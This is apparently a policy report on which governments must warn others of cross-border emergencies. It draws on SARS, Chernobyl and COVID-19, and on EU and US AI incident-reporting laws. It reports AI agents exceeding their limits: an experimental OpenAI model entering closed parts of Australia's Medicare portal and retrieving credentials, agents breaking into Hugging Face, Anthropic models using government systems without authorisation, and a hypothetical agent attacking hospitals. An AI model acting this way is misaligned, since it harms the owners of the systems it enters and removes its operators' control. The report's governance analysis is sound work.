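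*Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*, which looks back on the SARS epidemic after ten years, attributes China's delay in reporting the disease to weak investigation and laboratory testing as well as a lack of transparency. Heymann and Rodier (2004), in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS*, describe how Canadian and American surveillance systems picked up media reports of a Chinese flu outbreak in late November. WHO asked China about it twice in December and got a detailed, reassuring answer about influenza. There probably was an influenza outbreak, but SARS was spreading at the same time in small clusters that looked unrelated.

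By February, however, secrecy is the more likely explanation. On 10 February, WHO's Beijing office received an email about an infectious disease said to have killed more than 100 people. The next day, the city of Guangzhou told the press that the disease had been spreading there for more than a month, and the ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths. The ministry soon added that the outbreak was coming under control. Later that month, an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong. The virus eventually infected more than 8,000 people in 29 countries, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*.

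Governments had been revising the health regulations since 1995, and SARS pushed them to finish. The 2005 version would have allowed WHO to follow up the email of February 2003 without waiting for a ministry to confirm it.

### What changed once states had a duty

Japan told the IAEA about the Fukushima accident almost as it happened. By 21:10 UTC on 11 March 2011, less than 16 hours after the earthquake, Japanese officials had reported that pressure was rising inside one reactor and that they had decided to release some of it, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update* (2011). Other countries could therefore learn of a radioactive release before it took place. But a magnitude 9.0 earthquake can't be hidden, and the agency's emergency manager was alerted to possible damage at four Japanese plants because of it (IAEA, 2011). Fukushima is good evidence that a notification system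 can work, but weaker evidence that a government would disclose an accident nobody else had noticed.

Japan was less forthcoming three weeks later. On 4 April, TEPCO, the private company that ran the plant, began pumping more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the Pacific. Japan's foreign minister said the government had briefed foreign diplomats a few hours earlier, according to Kyodo News' *Japan defends radioactive water disposal, vows to fully inform world* (2011). The government's spokesman said that Japan had contacted the IAEA instead of individual neighbours because the plant was on the Pacific coast, and that the water would not immediately contaminate other countries. South Korea and China criticised the lack of advance warning, according to *Fukushima Daiichi water only lightly contaminated* in Maclean's.

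Japan had a reasonable legal defence, since the nuclear convention lets a state notify affected countries through the IAEA. The dispute still shows a weakness in giving the duty to notify to the state where the accident happens. That state is also the first to judge which other countries are at risk, and it has an interest in identifying as few as possible.

COVID-19 tested the revised health regulations. On 30 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia cases of unknown origin, and a Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found in *COVID-19* (2021) that WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December by three routes. None was a notification from China's national government. Taiwan's disease control agency had seen the press reports and emailed WHO for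 more information, a disease-monitoring website had posted a machine translation of the article, and WHO's office in China had noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan.

WHO asked China for information on 1 January 2020. It formally requested verification on 3 January, and Chinese officials briefed it on 44 cases the same day. WHO alerted all governments on 5 January. The International Health Regulations give a national authority 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify WHO. If the 48 hours began with the Wuhan notices, the deadline was 2 January and China was about a day late. China may have met the deadline if the national authority learned of the cases later than Wuhan's hospitals did.

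Later information arrived more slowly than the first notice. A Wuhan laboratory had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January, but no complete sequence was public until 11 January. Chinese experts confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, although the panel found that there had been signs by the end of December that this was likely. A rule that sets a deadline only for the first notice would miss these delays, which probably mattered more than the timing of that notice.

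The panel concluded that the regulations were too slow for a virus of this kind, partly because they put verification and confidentiality ahead of speed. It chose not to assign blame. Lawrence Gostin, a health lawyer at Georgetown University, called this a weakness, telling Gulf News that the panel had failed to hold China accountable despite marked delays in its reporting. The panel also criticized other governments, most of which did little in February after WHO had declared an emergency. They had already been warned, so a better notification rule alone would not have made them act.

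### Two prompt notifications

Governments sometimes report bad news quickly. In April 2009 Mexico notified WHO's regional office of an unusual outbreak of respiratory illness, and on 18 April the United States notified WHO of a new strain of influenza found in just two children in California. In *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*, Katz (2009) argues that the revised regulations worked essentially as designed. WHO had needed a Saturday press conference to alert the world to SARS, whereas in 2009 it could contact a designated office in each country. Mexico was slower than the United States, since its surveillance system had flagged unusual numbers of cases on 18 March but it did not notify WHO until April.

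South Africa notified WHO of the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021. *Genetic diversity and spread dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 variants present in African populations* dates the earliest South African sample to 8 November, so within 16 days of collecting it, scientists had sequenced and recognised the variant and the government had reported it. WHO named it a variant of concern two days after the notification, according to *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa*.

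The starting points in the table differ, because an explosion has an exact time and an outbreak doesn't.

| Emergency | Duty to warn | Time before the government told others | Evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 954 | None clear | Hours after the re-entry | The United States knew of the satellite |
| Chernobyl | None clear | Nearly 68 hours after the explosion | Swedish and Polish instruments from the second day |
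| SARS | None | 87 days after the first known case | Foreign surveillance of Chinese media, then an email to WHO |
| H1N1 influenza (Mexico) | Health regulations | About four weeks after the first alert | WHO's regional office was in discussions with Mexico from 11 April |
| Fukushima | Nuclear convention | Less than 16 hours after the earthquake | The earthquake was public |
| COVID-19 | Health regulations | Four days after Wuhan's notices | Taiwan and a disease-monitoring website |
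| Omicron | Health regulations | 16 days after the earliest sample | Botswana had samples too |

### Who found out first

In four of the five main cases, all but Fukushima, outsiders had useful evidence before the responsible government gave a proper warning. These outsiders were not always the worst affected. Sweden was in the path of the Chernobyl fallout, but the United States learned of Cosmos 954 through its own means, and Taiwan was reading the Chinese press. If only the state in control had been allowed to raise the alarm, the outsiders' evidence would have gone unused.

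Warnings seem to have come faster where a duty to notify existed, but seven cases can't establish that the duty was the reason. Communications also improved between 1978 and 2021, which may explain some of the difference. The cases may also overrepresent failures, because investigators write long reports about them, while a prompt notification that leads to nothing usually leaves a short message in a file. Heymann and Rodier mention that by 2004 WHO's outbreak network was dealing with more than 50 outbreaks a year in developing countries, few of which people outside public health remember.

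The four emergencies in which silence was most criticised also involve only two governments, the Soviet Union and China. It is hard to tell whether they kept quiet because they controlled the hazard or because they were secretive about most things. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* gives some support to the second explanation, since it links wider internet access and a freer press to faster reporting of outbreaks. A democratic government with an AI laboratory might behave more like Japan. But it would depend on a private company for the facts, and a private company ran the hazardous activity in only one of these cases, Fukushima.

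Sweden and Canada also had physical evidence of where the hazard came from, which State C's technicians would lack. Swedish scientists could identify a reactor accident from an air filter, and Canadian searchers found a fragment of Cosmos 954 with Cyrillic letters on it.

### What governments lose by giving a warning

Countries have had an informal bargain about disease since the first international sanitary conference in 1851. A state reports its outbreaks, and in return other states limit the restrictions they place on its trade and travellers. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* calls this the "classical regime" of international health. Governments have often failed to limit their restrictions as the bargain requires.

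After Mexico and the United States reported the new influenza in 2009, some countries stopped importing American pork, although cooked pork doesn't transmit the virus. Others quarantined North Americans whether or not they had been exposed. After South Africa reported Omicron, Britain led other countries in banning flights from southern Africa. *Omicron*, a review of the episode, reports that Britain lifted its ban on 15 December 2021, when the variant was already the dominant strain there. *The End of the Beginning?* describes severe economic consequences for southern Africa, especially for tourism.

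Such penalties can also hit countries that had no control over the hazard. The European Community's ban on food from Eastern Europe after Chernobyl cost Poland a million dollars in May 1986 alone, according to Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident*. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* notes that tourism fell across Africa after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Poland and the African countries without Ebola could not have avoided these losses by being more open.

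Courts have rarely made governments pay much for failing to warn other states. Malone found that people seeking compensation from the Soviet Union had almost no means of enforcing a claim. The British agriculture minister said Britain was considering a claim but was hesitant because Scandinavian countries might then claim against Britain for acid rain.

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) provides the best quantitative evidence on incentives. It examines which of 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases to WHO. After an outbreak at the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and its officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries known to have the disease. The vaccine cost $55, which many pilgrims could not afford. In 1996 WHO and its partners began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries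 whose reports showed an epidemic. Governments therefore had less reason to report cases after the Saudi requirement, and more reason to report them from 1996.

Governments appear to have responded to both changes. Under the Saudi rule, an additional 5% of countries stopped reporting meningitis each year compared with the earlier trend. After the vaccine programme began, the trend reversed, and about 6% more countries reported each year. Measles reporting, which neither policy affected, showed no similar break. When the researchers used measles as a control, the fall in meningitis reporting became smaller and statistically weaker, but the later rise remained. WHO also standardised its reporting methods at about the time the vaccine programme began, which explains some of the improvement. The researchers caution that this kind of study can't prove causation.

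The fall in reporting was much larger outside the "meningitis belt", the band of 21 countries where epidemics are common. Nobody would have believed a country inside the belt that suddenly reported no cases, but a country with a history of small outbreaks could stop reporting without attracting attention. Governments seem to have withheld reports mainly where others were unlikely to notice, which also fits Dobrynin's remark in 1986 that the Americans would notice the explosion anyway.

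The same pressures exist within countries. An epidemiologist interviewed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* described a municipality that did not want to declare a cholera outbreak because the local economy depended on tourists. According to *HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19*, China tried to bypass local officials after SARS by introducing an online system in 2004 that let hospitals report suspected cases of 37 diseases directly to national authorities.

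Penalties don't always stop governments from reporting. South Africa reported Omicron even though it could have seen what happened to Mexico in 2009. But its scientists had already been sharing their genetic data internationally, which would have made the variant hard to hide. State A would face less of that pressure. If only its company held the agent's logs, State A could deny any connection with the hospital attack as plausibly as a country outside the meningitis belt could deny an outbreak. It would have more reason to warn other states if doing so brought help containing the agent, much as reporting meningitis brought vaccine, and if those states didn't respond by banning all of the company's products.

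## What national and EU laws require AI companies to report

State A's government can warn State C only if it knows about the hospital attack, and the people who know about it work for a private company. Laws that make AI companies report incidents therefore largely determine which governments can notify. They also affect when a duty to notify begins, because the 2001 articles on prevention require a government to act once it learns of an emergency.

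A growing number of laws require some AI companies to report to an authority, but none of the main laws appears to require that authority to notify a country outside the EU.

### Which companies the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act can apply to State A's company even if the company has no office in Europe. Article 2 covers any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a system or model and supplies it under its own name. Before offering a general-purpose model in the EU, a non-EU provider must usually appoint a representative there whom regulators can contact.

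The Act applies because the company wants European customers, which is not quite the same as basing jurisdiction on the company, the computers or the territory. EU officials could therefore learn about an attack that ran from State B and hit State C, both outside the EU, while State C's own officials were still looking for the cause.

The Act's most detailed reporting rule, Article 73, covers high-risk systems. The Act mostly defines these by their intended use, such as screening job applicants, dispatching ambulances or helping to run a power grid. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (a product-safety regulator) of the member state where the incident occurred. Serious incidents include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU rules that protect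 fundamental rights.

An affected EU state would thus hear directly from a foreign company, without waiting for that company's government to notify it. The deadlines of two, ten or 15 days start when the provider or, in some cases, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later. The national authority must then notify the European Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted on the report.

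The rule has two large gaps for a case like the hospital attack. If all the harm occurs outside the EU, the incident did not occur in any member state, so Article 73 provides nobody to report to. The rule also covers only high-risk systems, and the agent was a general research tool, which probably would not count as one. Ending up in a hospital network would not by itself make it high-risk.

In July 2026 the EU also changed who receives many of these reports. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows a new paragraph 1a in Article 75. The paragraph applies to most high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but not to those used in critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must report to the Commission's AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to the member state where the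 provider or its legal representative is located.

Suppose an American company with a representative in Ireland sells an ambulance-dispatching system built on its own model, and the system fails in Portugal. Under Article 73, the company would report to Portugal, but under the new paragraph it would report to the AI Office, which would have to tell Ireland. Portugal might still learn of the failure through the EU's general product-safety procedures, but the new paragraph does not mention the state where people were hurt. For these systems, the EU has therefore moved from basing reporting on where the harm occurs towards basing it on jurisdiction over the company.

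### What is in force in December 2026

Article 73 is in force, but it may not yet require anyone to report. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, and most of the Act's remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August. But in the text the Council of the EU (2026) published, the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems covered by certain product-safety laws. A provider can argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so Article 73 does not cover any.

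A company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design.

The Commission also missed Article 73's deadline of 2 August 2025 for issuing guidance. It issued a draft on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

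### Reports about the most capable models

Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, matters more for incidents like the hospital attack. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the article as requiring providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Article 55 does not specify when reporting to a national authority is appropriate, or which country's authority should receive the report.

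The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply, fills in the deadlines. A company that has signed it must send a first report within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model's weights
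- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules

The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The process starts once the company reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still report incidents under Article 55, but the code's fixed deadlines don't apply to them.

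The hospital attack would probably fall under the five-day rule. The two-day rule might not apply, because it requires irreversible disruption and hospitals can usually restore a booking system. Five days is a long time to leave State C without an explanation, though a company that waited until the last day would have trouble showing that it had reported without undue delay.

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It also made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. This should make companies somewhat less afraid to report early.

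It is less clear whether Article 55 covers models that companies are still testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model reaches the market, but a company may test a new version of a model it already sells. Commentators disagree even about the best-known case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the incident but that the rule may not cover future ones. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that OpenAI had to report it.

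Near misses are mostly outside the rules too. Under the Code of Practice, providers report a near miss to the AI Office only if they judge that it undermines their case for the model's safety. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that the EU and American states require reports of near misses, and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Near-miss reports would let governments warn other countries before anyone is hurt.

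The AI Office can share the reports it receives with countries outside the EU but does not have to. Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality arrangement with them. A country without one could not receive confidential information this way, and many of the countries most likely to be in State C's position have small AI regulators or none.

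### How the EU chooses a lead authority

EU countries faced a similar conflict before AI agents, because a company in one member state can lose the data of people in all the others. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation responsible for personal data must report a breach within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An organisation that operates across the EU reports to one lead authority, which is the regulator of the state where it has its main establishment, normally its central administration in the EU. The lead authority must share relevant information with regulators in other member states where people are substantially affected.

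Companies with no establishment in the EU, however, should report a data breach to every member state where affected people live, according to guidance from the EU's data protection regulators. This applies even if they have a representative in one of those states. In the ambulance example, a data breach would therefore have to be reported to Portugal, whereas under the AI Act the incident report now goes to the AI Office and then to Ireland.

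The NIS2 directive on network security has a stronger rule on notifying other countries. It covers hospitals, energy companies, cloud providers and many other organisations. Most of them report to the state where they are established, but cloud companies report to the state where they take their main cybersecurity decisions. Organisations must send a first warning within 24 hours and indicate whether the incident could have effects across borders. If the incident concerns two or more member states, the state that received the warning must, where appropriate, inform the other affected states and the EU's cybersecurity agency without undue delay.

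NIS2 comes close to what State C needs, except that the victim does the reporting. An organisation must report incidents that affect its own services, so the hospitals would have to report, but the AI company would not have to say what its agent had done to them. The GDPR has the same limitation if the patient records belong to the hospitals. Article 55 of the AI Act is unusual because it requires information from the company whose model caused the harm.

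The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, may apply to the maker of the scheduling software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. They must send a first warning within 24 hours to a cybersecurity team in the member state of their main establishment. That team must normally pass the report without delay to the other member states where the product is on sale.

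This could be the most useful rule in EU law for the hospital case, because it would warn countries whose hospitals used the same software, even though nobody there had been attacked yet. The rule allows a delay in exceptional cases if circulating the details would create a security risk. But the law defines active exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor", and a manufacturer could argue that an agent nobody had told to attack does not qualify.

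All three laws treat who receives a report and who needs the information as separate questions. A company can report to a single authority because that authority must then inform the others. The AI Act does this only in part. National authorities must notify the Commission, but the Act's newest rule sends the information towards the company's state without an equally clear duty to tell the victims' state.

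A lead authority can also cause delays. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and critics of the GDPR have complained for years that Irish regulators handle the resulting cases slowly. A country that benefits from a company's jobs and taxes may be slow to publicise the company's failures, just as State A might be. Inside the EU, a board of data protection regulators can overrule a lead authority in some disputes, and the EU's court can hold a member state to its duties, but State C has nobody to appeal to if State A fails to pass on a report.

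### California, New York and Illinois

The developer is most likely to be in the United States, where binding rules on AI incidents come from individual states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold. The law does not require the company to have its headquarters in California or the harm to occur there.

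SB 53 covers far fewer events than that reach suggests. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

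A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company would have to report if a patient in State C was injured because the agent had escaped its developer's control, but probably not if the hospitals turned ambulances away and everyone still reached treatment in time. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold either.

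The developer sends the ordinary 15-day report to the Office of Emergency Services. When there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The wording does not clearly exclude an authority in State C, but a company with only 24 hours to report would be more likely to contact one in California.

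The office may share reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but not with foreign governments. It must weigh trade secrets and national security before sharing a report. State C would hear through official channels only if California chose to tell the federal government, which then chose to tell State C.

SB 53 covers incidents during a company's internal use of a model, which the EU rules may miss. Members of the public can also report to the Office of Emergency Services, so in principle a technician in State C could too. The law's fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A fine of that size gives a company with billions in revenue little reason to disclose something embarrassing.

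New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but neither applies until 2027. New York's reports will go to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Faster reports would help, but from 2027 one incident could lead to separate reports in three American states.

US state laws aimed at the largest developers also miss many of the people who run AI agents. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point to open models in response to New York's new rules. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If a customer in State D ran such a model on its own machines, no frontier-developer law would require the customer to report an incident. Matias and Zhang argue for incident reporting that is independent of the developers.

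### The White House's reporting process

In October 2026 the White House began to build a federal process, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government and other systems without authorisation. On 9 October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step (Aydogan 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Its statement mentioned no penalties or means of enforcement. The task force said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

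A government can announce an obligation without having the legal power to impose it, and this statement probably doesn't bind anyone. Companies that want government contracts or fear stricter rules may still comply.

The task force formally adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for its work, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The period therefore ends in mid-February 2027. The task force's members also assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and similar events to the federal government, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

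The choice of a defence official could affect other countries. The Pentagon can handle sensitive reports and has close links with allied armed forces. But it may classify a report that a health ministry in State C urgently needs, and it is not the obvious office to contact a country that has poor relations with the United States.

The day after the meeting, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It lists ten practices, and the last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance defines a "control incident" as significant actions by an agent that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Because this definition doesn't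 require harm, it covers near misses that SB 53 and Article 55 mostly leave out. A company that followed the guidance would contact State C's hospitals and tell the American government, which could then notify State C's government.

On 3 December the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals in a separate, nonbinding accord. The deadline for hiring outside safety auditors is the end of the month. The signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) mentions internal safety controls but not incident reporting, so the federal process remains unfinished.

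### Twenty countries and regions that build no frontier models

Most governments have neither a leading AI company nor the EU's bargaining power. The August 2026 study *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* is the best evidence on what they require. It covers the EU and 19 national jurisdictions, from Kenya and Peru to Japan and the United Kingdom. It includes only jurisdictions without a company that has trained a model above California's threshold, which excludes the United States and China.

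Five researchers examined laws, regulations, official guidance, strategies and bills between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They worked from the original texts and broke 101 documents into individual provisions. They recorded that a country had no reporting rule only after completing a set search procedure. An outside expert on each jurisdiction checked for missing documents. The researchers counted a provision as a reporting duty only if death or another serious harm triggered it, so a duty to report only near misses would not have counted.

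The study found 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of reporting. It argues that a duty to report is enforceable only if it has a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only three provisions set both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the EU's AI Act, and the third is a Brazilian rule that gives users of generative AI in the courts 72 hours to report.

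Nine of the 27 provisions apply to providers. Of those nine, only three are binding and in force, all under EU law. The study found no binding duty in force outside the EU for providers to report serious AI incidents.

Some countries come close to requiring AI providers to report incidents. South Korea has a binding AI law with duties for providers, but its reporting rule is in voluntary guidance for financial companies. That guidance covers even a concern that an incident may occur, which is more than the EU requires companies to report. South Korea was consulting on a further rule when the study appeared. India's cybersecurity agency sets a six-hour deadline in its guidelines, the shortest the researchers found, but none of India's five reporting provisions applies to the company that built the model. Brazil's general AI bill would cover providers, but it has been before the legislature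 for more than three years. Australia is also planning a law.

The finding covers only rules about general-purpose AI and excludes defence and national security. A company in one of these countries may still have to report a hack or a data breach under ordinary laws that don't mention AI. China also has general rules of this kind, in force since November 2025, which require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. But an AI accident can fall outside all such laws if it involves no data breach or service failure at the company itself.

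The gap matters most for affected states. A country without a frontier developer can't inspect a foreign developer's offices or order its engineers to hand over logs, but it can make reporting a condition of selling there, as the EU does. A country with a small market has less leverage, since a company may prefer to leave. Even so, a reporting duty in State C would require the company to warn State C's government directly, whether or not State A was willing to pass the warning on.

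### Who receives the reports

The statutes don't show how often companies report or what officials do next. California keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, beginning in 2027. The EU's reports are not public either. GovAI notes that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, company announcements, hacked firms and government testers. This suggests that the reporting laws are working badly but doesn't prove it, since regulators may have received confidential reports.

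OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It is much harder to find out whether any authority has passed a company's report to a foreign government. Officials may do so informally, through intelligence or cybersecurity contacts, and the text of the laws would not show it.

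The table compares the routes a report can take. "Abroad" includes other EU member states.

| Law | Basis of jurisdiction | Recipient | Deadline | Duty to pass the report abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (may not bite before December 2027) | High-risk system on the EU market | Member state where the incident occurred | 2, 10 or 15 days | To the Commission; none outside the EU |
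| EU AI Act, Article 75(1a) (same doubt) | High-risk system built on the provider's own general-purpose model | AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | To the member state of the provider or its representative; none outside the EU |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Model with systemic risk on the EU market | AI Office; national authorities "as appropriate" | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | None outside the EU; sharing allowed |
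| GDPR | Establishment in the EU, or handling the data of people there | Lead authority; every affected member state if the company has no EU establishment | 72 hours | To other member states concerned |
| NIS2 | Usually establishment in a member state | That state's cybersecurity authority | 24 hours, then 72 hours | To other affected member states, where appropriate |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Product on the EU market | Cybersecurity team in the state of main establishment, and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, then 72 hours | To member states where the product is on sale |
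| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if danger is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours | None; may tell the federal government |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developer of a frontier model | Office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | None apparent |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Developer of a frontier model | State authorities | 72 hours | None apparent |
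| White House process (unfinished) | AI developers, with no stated legal basis | Federal officials | "Immediately" | None announced |

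## The AI incidents of 2026 and who told whom

None of these laws gave Australia a right to be told about the OpenAI agent that entered its Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, so the case shows how a company and several governments acted with hardly any rules to follow. It is also the best documented incident of the year, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November in response to a senator's request. Information Age used them to compile a timeline.

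### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, a federal agency, runs Medicare. In June OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it didn't plan to release, without all the safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI meant the model to use published statistics, according to the company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). When the model had trouble finding the figures, it got into parts of the portal that were closed to the public.

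The Medicare breach happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, which was late morning on 18 June in San Francisco. Neither Services Australia nor OpenAI noticed. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched billions of past training and evaluation runs for other victims. Its security team had a record of the Medicare breach by 12 August.

OpenAI waited another four weeks before it told anyone in Australia. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Canberra time, it emailed Services Australia at an address where members of the public can report security weaknesses, offering a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff found the email on the afternoon of 11 September during a daily check of the inbox, began testing the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's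 AI Safety Institute heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

About 92 days passed between the intrusion and the news reaching the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, apparently nobody knew about the breach. For the next 29, OpenAI knew and Australia did not. The news then took nine days to move through the Australian government. A duty on the United States to notify Australia could have shortened only the 29 days, and only if OpenAI had first reported to the US government. Australia could have avoided most of the nine-day delay itself, with an inbox monitored at night and a rule about whom to call.

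The email was also wrong, or at least incomplete, about credentials such as passwords and keys. It said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, but the company's public statement less than three weeks later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The two documents may have used the word "credentials" differently. But an agency that relied on the email might have left its passwords unchanged, so a rule that requires a first warning but no corrections to it would be weak.

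The Medicare portal was one of four Australian sites in OpenAI's statement. The others belonged to a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, Victoria's health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency. The institute's material appears to have been public already, and OpenAI considered it unclear whether the Victorian data should have been public. The company later disclosed another incident, involving the New South Wales national parks service. Several of these bodies answer to state governments, so even if the US government had promptly told Australia's federal government, the federal government would still have had to pass the news on to them.

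Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Medicare breach public on 23 September at the UN General Assembly in New York, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). His speech was the closest any state came to warning the others, and it came from Australia, the victim. It reached every government at once, but a speech is a poor way to pass on the details that a network administrator needs.

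### Whether Washington knew

The public record doesn't show whether the US government knew about the Medicare breach before Australia did. Australian officials credit only OpenAI with telling them. In describing the incident, the *Terms of Reference* for a review by the prime minister's department (PM&C) refers to reporting from OpenAI and mentions no other government. Information Age's timeline mentions no American official in the days between the email and the agency's confirmation of the weakness.

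This is fairly good evidence that the first warning came from the company, but it doesn't rule out an earlier private call between governments. The minister responsible for Services Australia tabled the documents, and her files would not necessarily include messages between intelligence agencies. The United States and Australia share a lot of intelligence and don't normally publish it.

Some American politicians were already asking about OpenAI's agents. On 3 August, the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity requested a briefing on the Hugging Face break-in, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). In a letter dated 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of new evidence that the agents' campaign had been more sprawling than the company had disclosed. OpenAI sent its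 email to Services Australia the same day, California time. Neither the subcommittee's request nor the opening of the senator's letter refers to Medicare. OpenAI had already recorded the Medicare breach when the senator wrote, so the right question might have revealed it.

Even if federal officials had known in August, international law probably would not have required them to tell Australia. The 2001 articles on prevention cover only significant harm, and Albanese called the direct implications of the breach minor. State C in the hospital case would have a much stronger claim to be told. Because the United States may never have had a duty to notify Australia, the lack of any known American warning is poor evidence that it would break such a duty.

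It is just as unclear where the agent was running. The long extracts from OpenAI's statement in Gibson's article describe the model, the task and the data it retrieved, but don't name a data centre or a country. The United States is the natural guess because OpenAI has its headquarters and much of its computing power there, but the company also uses other firms' data centres and has announced projects abroad, including one in the United Arab Emirates. If the duty to notify fell on the country where the servers were, Australians still couldn't tell from OpenAI's account which government should have notified them.

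### OpenAI's apology

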